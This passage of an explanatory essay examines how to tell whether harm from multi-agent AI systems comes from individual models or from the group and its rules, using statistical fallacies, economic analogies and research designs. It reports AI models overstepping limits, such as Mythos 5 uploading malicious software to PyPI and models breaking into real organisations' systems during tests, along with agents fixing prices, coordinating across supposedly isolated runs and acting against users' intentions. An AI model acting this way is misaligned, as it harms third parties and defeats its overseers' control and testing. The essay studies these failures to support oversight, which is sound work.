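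Nobody in the queue is irrational or has anything to gain from misleading the others. But cascade theory does not fit De Marzo and colleagues' agents well. People in a cascade follow others because the others may have information they lack. When fifty copies of one model have the same information, the choices of forty-nine give the fiftieth no new information, so a rational copy would ignore them. The agents followed the majority anyway. To predict this, a researcher has to measure how the model responds to a majority, because knowing each agent's incentives does not help.

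### When people's preferences change

Setting a tax on harm requires measuring the harm, which is difficult if AI changes what people want. Suppose a person values an evening with friends at 8 and an evening with an AI companion at 5. After a year with the companion, the person values an evening with it at 9 and still values an evening with friends at 8. Swapping friends for the companion leaves the person worse off by 3 under the original preferences and better off by 1 under the new ones. An economist has to choose which preferences to use before calculating the right tax or deciding whether there should be a subsidy instead.

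Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to influence culture more deeply as it becomes a companion, an adviser and a producer of entertainment. They give an early example of a pattern spreading through machines. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Users published their conversations, and these became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. The harm was small, and the example concerns what models do, so it is only indirect evidence about what people will come to want.

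*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that people will correct harmful changes by copying those who are visibly doing well. This may work for addictive entertainment, because people addicted to it often look unhappy. It would work less well if the change also altered what people regard as doing well.

Economists have also studied changing preferences. In 1988 Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy modelled addiction by letting past consumption raise the value of consuming more, and others have examined how markets shape people's values. These theories can describe how the person came to prefer the companion, but they do not settle whether the earlier or the later preference should count. Nor does calling the result misalignment, because someone still has to choose the alignment target.

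### Different predictions and advice

A fair test of the new term is whether people who use it would predict or recommend anything that an economist would not. They would not in the case of the two firms, because the payoffs are enough to predict what both agents will do, and a tax, liability or an agreement would fix the problem.

Payoffs alone are less useful for predicting behavior when models respond differently to the same situation. Anthropic gave every model the same contradictory instructions for rewriting a program, but Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce and the older models usually did not. Predicting this difference requires facts about each model's dispositions, which the older theories can't supply without new measurements. Economists who study how real people depart from rational choice would not be surprised. The new research therefore adds facts about AI models more than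 a new theory of groups.

Developers can also change the participants, a remedy that economists rarely have. Suppose a developer trains each of the two agents to give the other firm's loss a fraction *w* of the weight it gives its own firm's gain. An agent now acts only if 5 is greater than 8*w*, so both agents hold back once *w* exceeds 0.625. If *w* is 0.5, both still act and each firm still loses 3, the same result as with selfish agents, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the training was useless.

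A firm could gain 5 by replacing its considerate agent with a selfish one, so the benefits of training agents to be considerate may not last without a tax or an agreement. Critch's essay therefore recommends both giving agents strong preferences against pushing people aside and reducing the pressure to compete. An economist might well have suggested reducing the pressure to compete, but would usually have taken the participants' preferences as given.

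The choice of term also affects where researchers put their effort. Christiano thinks the easiest way to reduce the danger is further work on making each AI serve its principal. Critch would direct new researchers towards bargaining and cooperation between companies or countries, because AI companies already have good commercial reasons to make their systems do what the companies want. Christiano doubts those reasons are enough, since customers may be satisfied with an AI that only appears to do a good job.

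The advice differs most clearly on how to support people who lose their jobs. If the problem is only that AI's owners gain while workers lose, governments can tax the owners and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. They would pair redistribution with measures that preserve people's influence, such as stronger democratic processes, AI delegates that argue for people's interests, and limits on how much AI may own or decide. Political scientists who study rentier states could have given much the same warning, so it is new mainly to people who think of alignment as a property of AI models.

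Such limits have drawbacks. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. The paper also favors leaving much of the work until later, when the problem is easier to see and better AI can help. Kulveit and colleagues have reason to object to waiting, because they expect the voters and officials who would have to act later to lose influence in the meantime.

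## Mistakes in reasoning between group harms and individual goals

It is easy to misjudge a group's members from the group's record, or the group from its members' records. Statisticians and psychologists have studied several forms of this mistake. With AI systems, each can lead people to retrain a model when they should change the rules around it, or the reverse.

### Literacy and birthplace

*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) used census figures to show that immigrants in the United States in 1930 were more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country, even though states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Among people aged ten and over, about 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of the native-born. The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was 0.118 across individuals, −0.526 across states,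 and −0.619 across nine larger regions. Someone who knew only the state figures might have wrongly guessed that immigrants read better than the native-born.

The usual explanation is that immigrants settled mostly in states where the native-born were well schooled. State totals do not show whether the illiterate people were immigrants or native-born. In a state of 100 people, with 20 foreign-born and 10 illiterate, all of the illiterate people could be immigrants, or none of them.

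Robinson also showed that the correlation across areas equals *k*₁*r* − *k*₂*q*, where *r* is the correlation across all individuals and *q* is the average correlation within areas. Both *k*₁ and *k*₂ are positive and depend on how much the areas differ, and *k*₁ is always larger. The sign can therefore flip between individuals and areas only if the correlation is stronger within areas than in the country as a whole.

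The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from data about groups. Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, points out that such conclusions can be wrong even for the individuals who supplied the data.

The same thing could happen with AI incidents. Suppose two firms each split 1,000 tasks between two models, one more careful than the other. The first firm does riskier work, so it uses the careful model more.

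| | Share of tasks given to the careful model | Harm from the careful model | Harm from the other model | Harm overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First firm | 60% | 2% | 6% | 3.6% |
| Second firm | 40% | 1% | 4% | 2.8% |

A regulator who saw only the first and last columns would find more harm at the firm where the careful model did more of the work, and might ban that model. But across both firms, the careful model causes harm in 1.6% of its tasks and the other model in 4.8%. Banning the careful model would raise the overall rate of harm from 3.2% to 5%. The regulator could avoid this mistake by asking which model did each task.

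A group's record is also a poor guide to its members' dispositions if unusual agents were more likely to join, as was probably true of the message board METR investigated.

### From a failed team to a faulty goal

Some researchers infer an agent's goals from its team's failures. *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies teams in which one agent assigns roles to the others. The researchers look for a decisive error, a step in a failed run where a different action would have led to success. They count the error as misalignment if the agent was following a generic idea of a good answer instead of the aims of its own role.

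The first part of this definition is easier to check than the second. A different action might have prevented the failure whether the agent had the wrong aim, lacked information or was not good enough at the task. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that a bad result alone does not show that the agent had a bad aim.

Ye and colleagues support their explanation by showing that feedback on earlier steps often helped the agents. With feedback from a small model trained for the purpose, a team running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised its score on a data-analysis test from 10.5 to 35.6. Ye and colleagues conclude that many team failures come from wrong aims more than from a lack of ability. However, good feedback would also help an agent that had the right aim but didn't know how to achieve it.

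In 19 of 24 comparisons, the team scored higher than a single agent before anyone added feedback, so the results don't show that the agents did well until they joined a team. Claude 3 Haiku, one of the older models tested, solved none of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition alone and 10% in a team. A developer who blamed such failures on the agents' aims might retrain them to follow their roles more closely when they needed to get better at mathematics.

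### Essays about Castro

Psychologists found a related mistake in judgements of individuals. In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) gave 51 American students a short essay for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba. They told some students that the essay's author had chosen the side, and others that an instructor had assigned it. The students then estimated the author's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour).

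| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro |
|---|---|---|
| Author chose the side | 59.62 | 17.38 |
| Instructor assigned the side | 44.10 | 22.87 |

Knowing about the assignment cut the gap between the two essays from about 42 points to 21. After two further experiments, Jones and Harris concluded that people allow for the situation, though perhaps less than they should. In 1977 the psychologist Lee Ross named this tendency the fundamental attribution error.

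Inferring a writer's attitude from an assigned essay can be reasonable. *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions* (Jennings, 2010) shows that such an essay provides information about its writer unless two conditions are both met. The instructor must have ignored the writers' attitudes when assigning sides, and the assignment must have swayed every writer equally, whatever they believed.

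In Jennings' model, a writer with attitude *a* who is asked to argue for position *p* writes an essay whose average position is *a*(1 − *s*) + *ps*, where *s* is the strength of the pressure, from 0 to 1. If *s* is 0.5 and the instructor asks for an essay at +2, an opponent at −2 will typically write a neutral essay, while a supporter at +2 will typically write one at +2. A wholehearted essay is therefore evidence that the writer supports the position. If *s* is 1, both write the same essay, so it is not evidence of the writer's attitude.

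Similar reasoning applies to an AI agent that breaks a rule under pressure. Suppose one model in ten has a harmful disposition and breaks the rule 90% of the time in any situation. The other nine break it 60% of the time when their instructions include a threat of shutdown and 5% of the time otherwise. If a model chosen at random breaks the rule without such a threat, there is a 67% chance that it has the harmful disposition. If it breaks the rule under threat, the chance is only 14%.

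If an operator sees the second violation and replaces the model with another one chosen at random, but the threat remains, the chance of a violation falls only from about 64% to 63%. Keeping the model and removing the threat would lower it to about 17%.

Real threats can make misconduct more common. Järviniemi and colleagues report that their results agree with earlier work by Lynch and colleagues, in which threats and conflicting goals had this effect. But a threat seldom fully excuses misconduct. In Vending-Bench Arena, where the instructions included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents, Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices and GPT-5.5 did not. Comparing several models in the same situation, and one model in several situations, shows how much of their behavior the situation explains.

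### Safe agents and unsafe deployments

The fallacy of composition is assuming that a whole must have a property because each of its parts has it. In AI safety, someone commits this fallacy by treating the fact that each model passed its tests as proof that a deployment of many models is safe.

The assumption can fail even if the agents never affect each other. If each of 100 agents behaves well on 99% of days and their lapses are independent, at least one of them misbehaves on about 63% of days (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

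When agents do affect each other, something true of each agent separately can be false of the group. In the imaginary job queue, for example, any one agent gains by sending more requests, but the group gains nothing if they all do.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) gives the example of a prediction market, where agents bet on future events and the prices are supposed to combine what they know. If the agents copy early bets and ignore minority views, the market may forecast badly even though each agent is competent. The operator could respond by publishing the market's overall position later. Making each agent a better forecaster might not help, because the agents would still copy others instead of using what they know.

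*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* concludes that nobody can reliably infer collective behaviour from individual agents alone. This is right as a warning, but tests of single agents can still be useful. Baumann and Starnini used single agents' answers to predict how posts would spread, and could do so because they also knew who followed whom.

Some properties carry over from individual agents to the group. If no agent can spend more than $100, ten agents cannot spend more than $1,000. Agrawal and colleagues proved that corrigibility also carries over in the special case where the values of the agents' actions simply add up. Where a property does not carry over automatically, the group may still have it. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* says that alignment does not compose "by default", which leaves open the possibility that a team organised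 by people could keep its constraints.

The same paper describes how a team can leave out a safeguard that its members would have included when working alone. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model's predictions with fixed rules that limited what the program could recommend. In 37 of 50 team runs, the program relied on a language model without such rules. A developer who checked only the single agents' programs would have seen safeguards in many of them that most of the teams' programs lacked. The direct check is to test the team as people will use it.

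Someone who believes that good agents guarantee a good group will probably respond to a group failure by trying to improve the agents, which may help but not be enough. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, telling each agent to put the system's rules first reduced the overuse of computing power but did not end it.

Data about individuals can also be too narrow to explain what happens to them. Harvard Medical School reports that Subramanian, Krieger and colleagues reanalysed Robinson's figures and concluded that researchers need to consider both the person and the context. For example, a person's chance of learning to read may depend on the state's schools as well as on where they were born.

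### A better model and more harm

A group of models can cause more harm even as each model becomes safer, if people start to use the models differently. Suppose an old model causes harm in 1% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and its replacement causes harm in 0.5% of easy tasks and 8% of hard ones. People gave the old model 900 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. They trust the new model more, so they give it 500 of each. The share of tasks that cause harm then rises from 1.9% to 4.25%.

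| | 900 easy, 100 hard | 500 easy, 500 hard |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| New model | 1.25% | 4.25% |

The operator sees harm rise from 1.9% to 4.25% and may conclude that the new model is worse. But going back to the old model while people keep assigning the same tasks would raise harm further, to 5.5%. Comparing the models separately on easy and hard tasks reveals the mistake. This is related to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every category reverses in the combined data.

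Harm still increased. It would make sense to have a person check the hard tasks, or to limit how many the model receives. Whether the change in use was a bad idea also depends on who did the hard tasks before. If people did them and caused harm 12% of the time, giving them to a model that caused harm 8% of the time was an improvement.

Incident counts from different sources are hard to compare because the exercises behind them differ. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, out of 141,006 runs in which they could have reached the internet. UK AISI found unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The second rate is almost 2,000 times the first, although Mythos 5 was among the models in both sets. Anthropic's total may include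 many runs in which the model had little reason to look outside the test environment.

A count of incidents is even less informative without the total number of tasks. According to the news site The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. To tell whether agents were getting worse, readers would also need to know how many tasks the agents did and how difficult those tasks were. METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, what the conditions were, and which safeguards were active.

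### Five harmful acts a day

Even when the tasks stay the same, the same number of harmful acts can have different causes. Suppose 100 agents commit an average of five harmful acts a day. Five agents may each commit one every day while the other 95 commit none, or every agent may have a 5% chance of committing one each day. On a day with five harmful acts, the operator would count the same total in both cases.

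The operator can begin to tell the two explanations apart on the second day. If the same five agents always offend, they will offend again. If all 100 agents have a 5% chance of offending each day, each of the first day's offenders has only a 5% chance of repeating, so the operator should see an agent offend two days in a row about once every four days. In that case, about 40 agents will have offended at least once after ten days.

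To tell whether harm comes from bad agents or from the system they work in, the operator has to record which agents offend. Daily totals are not enough, even over a long period. A steady five offences a day could come from the same five bad agents, or from a faulty schedule that gives an impossible task to five different agents each day.

Removing the five offenders solves the problem if they are always the same ones. If each of the 100 agents has a 5% chance of offending, the replacements will offend just as often, so retraining the shared model makes more sense. If a faulty schedule causes the offenses, the operator should fix the schedule.

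Copies of one model start out identical, so a lasting difference between them must come from something like their instructions, memory or tasks. But even a single copy can act differently when it faces the same situation twice, so one observation is a weak basis for judging it.

An internal Anthropic research model broke into a company's system, then identified the target as real and stopped. In July 2026, Anthropic cited the fact that it stopped as one reason for cautious optimism. When Anthropic's researchers later restarted the model from points in the same run, it usually continued the attack. Anthropic now says that the model may have stopped the first time by luck.

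### Blaming the set-up

People who have learned to look for the influence of the situation can also go too far and blame "the system" for behavior that came from a model's own dispositions. Anthropic's first account of these incidents is an example, although each run involved only one agent, so "the system" was a test and not a group.

The tests were hacking exercises in which a model had to find hidden information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of code, and 15 real systems installed it. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026.

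On 30 July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). Most of the fixes it proposed were changes to the tests, such as checking internet connections, watching the logs and stating which targets were allowed. But it also said that Mythos 5 had gone too far and needed more training in this area.

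In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew the diagnosis because it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. In its new assessment, the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever conclusion let them continue, and they pursued the task recklessly.

The researchers mainly read the models' actions and explanations, but they also tested the effect of changing what a model saw. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the earlier conversation were much more likely to recognise a real system. When researchers edited the record to make a simulation less plausible, the model was more willing to admit that it might do real harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often once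 researchers added signs that it had no permission.

In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so the gap may be different in real systems. Still, the set-up alone cannot explain why Mythos 5 acted so much worse than the other two.

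*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) makes a more general version of the structural excuse. It argues that treating a model's threats as failures of character is a category error, because models reproduce patterns of coercion learned from human data. That may be a good account of where the behaviour comes from, but the fault is still in the model. The model carries the disposition into each new job, and its developer can try to change it.

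*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that such dispositions exist. Training models to act like a particular kind of character changed their behaviour consistently across many settings while leaving their general abilities intact. An explanation based only on the setting would not predict this consistency.

Developers have an interest in blaming the set-up, and those who designed the set-up have an interest in blaming the model, but each can be right about part of the cause. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test machines had been cut off from the internet, so fixing the tests was worthwhile. But fixing them would not have made Mythos 5 any less reckless. The same model attacked a real software project in UK AISI's exercise, where the testers had allowed internet access.

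## Research designs that separate the two levels

Investigators can rarely tell from the record of one incident whether to blame the model or the group. Researchers who can rerun events have a better chance, because they can change either the model or the group and keep the other the same. The overloaded job queue in Anthropic's experiment is a useful case to plan a rerun for, because its cause is still unclear.

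### One agent alone, then a group

The simplest experiment is to run one copy of the model alone on the queue, then run ten copies together with the same instructions and tools. If the lone agent also sends 30 requests a second, the behaviour comes from the model. If it sends one a second alone but more in the group, the group induces the behaviour. If the agents each send no more requests in the group than they did alone and the queue still jams, the failure is at the system level.

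Shen and colleagues compared single agents with AI consultancies in this way. The design needs a further control, because a group has more chances to misbehave than a single agent does. Suppose a lone agent breaks a rule in 2% of runs. Among ten agents that never interact, at least one will break it in about 18% of runs (1 − 0.98¹⁰). A researcher should therefore also run ten isolated copies, combine their records, and attribute to interaction only misconduct above the 18% rate.

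Groups also use more computing power than single agents. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic looked for security flaws using both a coordinated team and independent agents that each searched a different part of the code. For the same amount of text generated, the team and the independent agents found similar numbers of flaws. Comparing the team with one agent on an ordinary budget would have made coordination look more useful than it was.

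It is hard to guarantee that agents in separate runs are isolated from each other. In UK AISI's cybersecurity exercise, according to Anderson, copies of Mythos 5 coordinated with agents in other runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. The model's 43 attempts may therefore not have been independent tests of a model acting alone.

### Changing the model or the rules

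A researcher can find out how much the model matters by replacing it in every position while keeping the roles, rules and message channels the same. Keeping the model and changing the rules, for example by counting only one request per agent per second, shows how much the structure matters. If the queue clears with a new model, the old model contributed to the backlog, but the rules may have too.

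Testing every model under every set of rules also measures the interaction effect, but it requires a larger experiment. Suppose each combination gets 100 runs and agents misbehave in about 20% of them. The margin of error is about 11 percentage points for the difference between two combinations, but about 16 points for the interaction. Measuring the interaction as precisely as that difference would take 200 runs of each of four combinations, rather than 100 runs of each of two. A small experiment that finds no interaction is therefore only weak evidence that there isn't one.

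Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced one agent in a pair to see whether the two would still fail on the same tasks. As a check, every version of their experiment also included a pair of agents that they left unchanged. If that pair's results had differed between versions, something other than the replacement would have caused the difference. They found no difference in any of 15 such comparisons.

They also warn that common measures of shared failure can mislead when the new model fails more or less often than the old one. Suppose two agents fail on the same half of all tasks, so the correlation between their failures is 1. A better model replaces the second agent and fails on only 10% of tasks, all of which the first agent also fails. The correlation drops to 0.33, as if the new model had mostly different weaknesses.

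### Cutting the channels between agents

Another design blocks messages between agents but keeps their number, roles, task and shared resources the same. If the bad result disappears, it depended on the messages. If it persists, the agents may be reacting separately to the same conditions, or they may have another way to influence each other. Anthropic's seller agents, for example, could still match prices after losing their private channel because they could read the public listings.

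Shared files can have the same effect. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work together. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it was not real. A researcher who blocked only the agents' chat would have left the file in place.

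Cutting communication can also make a task impossible for reasons unrelated to misalignment, since a coder cannot finish a program without knowing what the others have written. A milder restriction is to make each agent commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's. Reid and colleagues suggest this "blind voting" as a safeguard for deployed systems too.

### Rerunning one agent without its peers

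If a system has recorded all of an agent's inputs, a researcher can restart the agent from just before it misbehaved and change only the messages it had received from other agents. METR could not do this after the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI had deactivated the model.

A peer's message can carry both useful facts and a bad example, so a researcher who reruns an agent without its peers' messages should also rerun it with the same facts from a non-peer source, such as a log file. Suppose the agent joins an attack in 90% of reruns with the original messages and 20% without them. If it joins in 85% when it reads the facts in a log file, the information accounts for most of the effect. If it joins in only 25%, it is responding mainly to its peers.

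The edited record has to make sense, because an agent's earlier replies may refer to messages that the researcher has removed, and the agent may notice the gap and suspect a test. Restarting from before the first message avoids this. But the peers in a rerun cannot react to what the agent does, so the design cannot show how misconduct builds up as agents respond to each other.

### Size, order and fixed agents

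A researcher can also keep the model and instructions the same and vary how many agents take part, who speaks first or who can contact whom. If the result changes, the agents' dispositions alone cannot explain the change. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) varied the size of groups playing a guessing game. Each agent names a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate and do not know how many others are playing. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

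The obvious strategy of lowering one's number when the total is too high works badly in a group. If the total is 20 too high and ten agents each lower their number by 5, the new total is 30 too low. In 7,150 games with between 3 and 15 copies of GPT-4.1, each extra player lowered the odds of success by about 8%. The odds for a group of 15 were therefore about 37% of those for a group of three, although every player was the same model.

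Researchers can look for a tipping point by adding agents that always make the same choice, increasing their number until the others follow, and then removing them. If the group returns to its old choice, it followed the added agents only while they were present; otherwise, its own members are now reinforcing the new choice in one another. De Marzo and colleagues found both patterns, depending on the topic. A useful comparison is to show a lone agent an invented majority.

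### Measuring coordination

Riedl's main aim was to measure whether a group is more than a collection of individuals. The method is based on mutual information, which is how much you learn about one thing by knowing another, measured in bits. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

Suppose two agents each choose left or right at random, and a job succeeds only if they choose differently. One agent's choice alone doesn't help predict whether the job succeeds, but the two choices together determine it. The pair carries one bit of synergy, which is information available only from the parts together. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergy about results that matter for its task.

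Synergy alone does not prove coordination, though. The two agents in this example ignore each other, and the synergy comes from the rule for the job. Riedl therefore looked at how groups changed over time and compared the real records with shuffled ones. One of his scores is

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁),

where *I* is mutual information, *V*ₜ is the group's error in round *t*, and *X*ₖ,ₜ is agent *k*'s guess, adjusted for the target. A positive score means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate guesses do when their contributions are added up. One kind of shuffling shifts each agent's record in time, which keeps its own habits but breaks its timing with the others. If the real score is higher than the shuffled ones, individual habits do not explain it.

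Riedl ran 600 games with ten agents each. Only about 3.5% of the groups passed this test individually at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. The evidence comes from pooling the groups, whose typical score was above zero after corrections for bias. Agents instructed to think about what the others might do became more closely aligned as a group, but their success rate did not differ significantly from that of the other groups.

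The score can also miss synergy among copies that behave alike. If ten agents always make the same guess, and that guess gives one bit of information about the next error, the group's score is 1 − 10 = −9. Ten sellers charging identical prices could get a negative score for the same reason. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that such overlap can hide synergy. They add that a full analysis is impractical for six or more agents, so researchers usually study pairs or small subsets. They also note that experts disagree about how to define the quantities. Even a reliable score would not show whether the agents were coordinating on something harmful.

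### Tracing a failure to one agent

When a team fails, its operator may want to know which agent to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) defines a decisive error as a step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success, and attributes the failure to the earliest such step. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 failures. The best automatic methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

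Accuracy has since improved. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) had an AI model map how earlier work in each record influenced later work, then follow the map back to the error. Using Claude Opus 5, they found the right agent in 71.2% of failures and the right step in 55.2% for teams that a program had assembled. For a more elaborate team designed by people, they found the right agent in 63.8% and the right step in 29.3%. Opus 5 already found the right step in 46.4% of the program-assembled teams' failures by reading the raw record, so the map added about nine percentage points.

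The labels behind these percentages are uncertain. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to independently mark the faulty steps in 289 failures, and the experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might think a team of agents should have searched the web first, while another might see nothing wrong with starting by writing code.

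Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failures by single agents in simulated customer service. They looked for an action after which the agent could no longer complete the task, and found one in only 66 cases (11%). In most of the others, the agent had given up while success was still possible, and the researchers by convention labelled the point where it gave up. Across their data, a rule that always blamed the last step matched the labels between 67% and 96% of the time, although it used no information about what the agent did.

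In other collections of failures, every failure can be blamed on an agent. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, whose creators made 12,326 failures by taking successful runs and inserting one error into each. This makes the labels much more reliable, but a method may do well on such data without ever having to conclude that no agent was at fault. That would be the right answer for the imaginary job queue, where correcting one agent hardly reduces the traffic.

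In what Reid and colleagues call diffuse causation, harm comes from many individually reasonable actions and can be attributed only to the agents together. If a researcher corrects the agents one at a time and no single correction helps, that is evidence of diffuse causation. But the result would be the same if two agents each made a mistake serious enough to ruin the work, so the researcher should also try correcting several agents at once.

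### Screening markets for collusion

A competition authority may have only price data. Economists have developed statistical screens to detect price patterns that would be unusual in a competitive market, such as prices that hardly move. In 2006, Rosa Abrantes-Metz and colleagues found that after a bid-rigging conspiracy collapsed, the average price fell by 16% and the standard deviation of prices more than tripled. Steady costs can also keep prices steady, so a screen can justify an investigation but cannot prove collusion.

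Researchers who run a simulated market can test for collusion by changing the sellers' costs. Suppose sellers pay 10 for an item and buyers will pay up to 20. If the researcher raises the sellers' cost to 12, sellers that have competed their prices down to cost will raise them to 12, while a cartel that already charges 20 will keep its price the same. This test would have helped to interpret the matching prices in Anthropic's experiment.

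A researcher can also force one seller to cut its price for a single round, as Calvano and colleagues did with their pricing programs. The competitor cut its price in response, and both prices then gradually returned to their earlier level. This suggests that the threat of retaliation was keeping prices up. If the programs had merely failed to learn how to compete, there would have been no reason to expect retaliation.

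These tests detect a problem in the market as a whole, but they do not show whether one agent proposed a cartel or all of them learned separately to avoid price wars. That difference matters when deciding whether to retrain a model or change the market's rules.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a model as it works. Naagarajan and Streif measured how far these numbers in each run were from their average across successful runs. Given one failed and one successful run chosen at random, this measure ranked the failed one as more unusual about 79% of the time. Counting the steps in each run gave 72%, and asking another AI model to judge gave 43%, which is no better than guessing. For failures in which no tool had reported an error, the internal measure's score was only 62%.

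This method can detect that something is wrong with an agent's work, but it applies to one agent at a time. The two driving models that blocked the ambulance were each following a familiar rule, so their internal activity might have looked normal. Comparing an agent's activity when it works alone with its activity in a group could help detect induced misalignment, but it would not measure the joint outcome.

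### The methods compared

| Design or measurement | Level it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, isolated copies and a group | Agent, induced or system | Which feature of the group matters |
| Changing the model, same rules | Agent | Faults that all the tested models share |
| Changing the rules, same model | Induced or system | Dispositions that the new rules keep hidden |
| Every model under every set of rules | Interaction of model and rules | Small interactions, unless there are many runs |
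| Cutting communication | Induced or system | Influence through shared files or public prices |
| Rerunning one agent with altered messages | Induced | Behaviour that builds up as agents respond to each other |
| Varying size, order or network | Induced or system | Whether agents' conduct changed or only its combined effect |
| Adding and removing fixed agents | Induced | Shifts towards choices that nobody thought to test |
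| Information-theoretic tests | Coordination in the group | Whether it is harmful, and copies acting alike |
| Tracing a failure to one agent | Agent | Failures with no single culprit |
| Collusion screens | System | Which agents started it, and why |
| Internal activity | Agent | Harm from agents that are working normally |

### What developers test

Developers publish few tests of groups of AI agents. In August 2026, Anderson looked for such tests in system cards, the reports that developers release with new models. He listed only the simulated business competition Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5. In that model's card, Anthropic includes "multi-agent orchestration" among the abilities it tested.

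Anderson's list is slightly incomplete. Anthropic's earlier system card for Opus 4.6 gives a multi-agent score of 86.57% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) reports some results for the model both as a single agent and in a multi-agent mode. The multi-agent mode was worse at judging how likely its answers were to be right, with a calibration error of 0.26, compared with 0.19 for the single agent. The two modes differed only slightly in how readily they gave in to users' mistaken beliefs, and neither was consistently better.

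But xAI tested only the single agent for many of the behaviours that matter most for safety, including sabotage. In a test of whether it refuses malicious tasks, the single agent failed 30% of the time, and the card has no figure for the multi-agent mode. xAI left that mode out of its honesty test because the test requires changing the instructions in ways that would interfere with the individual agents' own instructions. Developers may therefore need to rebuild tests designed for one model before using them on a team of agents.

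The 2026 Australian report lists safeguards for organisations but makes no policy recommendations. It suggests checking a system's final output against the user's original request, as well as checking each agent's part. It also suggests recording every agent's actions, messages and relevant context, and giving each copy of a model its own lasting identity. An earlier report from the same institute, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), advised testing groups of agents in stages, starting with simulations and gradually increasing their exposure to real conditions.

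These records would let an operator rerun an incident and see whether the same agents keep causing problems. An organisation can collect them for all its own agents. When agents from different organisations interact, each organisation may hold only part of the record, and the organisations would have to agree beforehand to share their parts.
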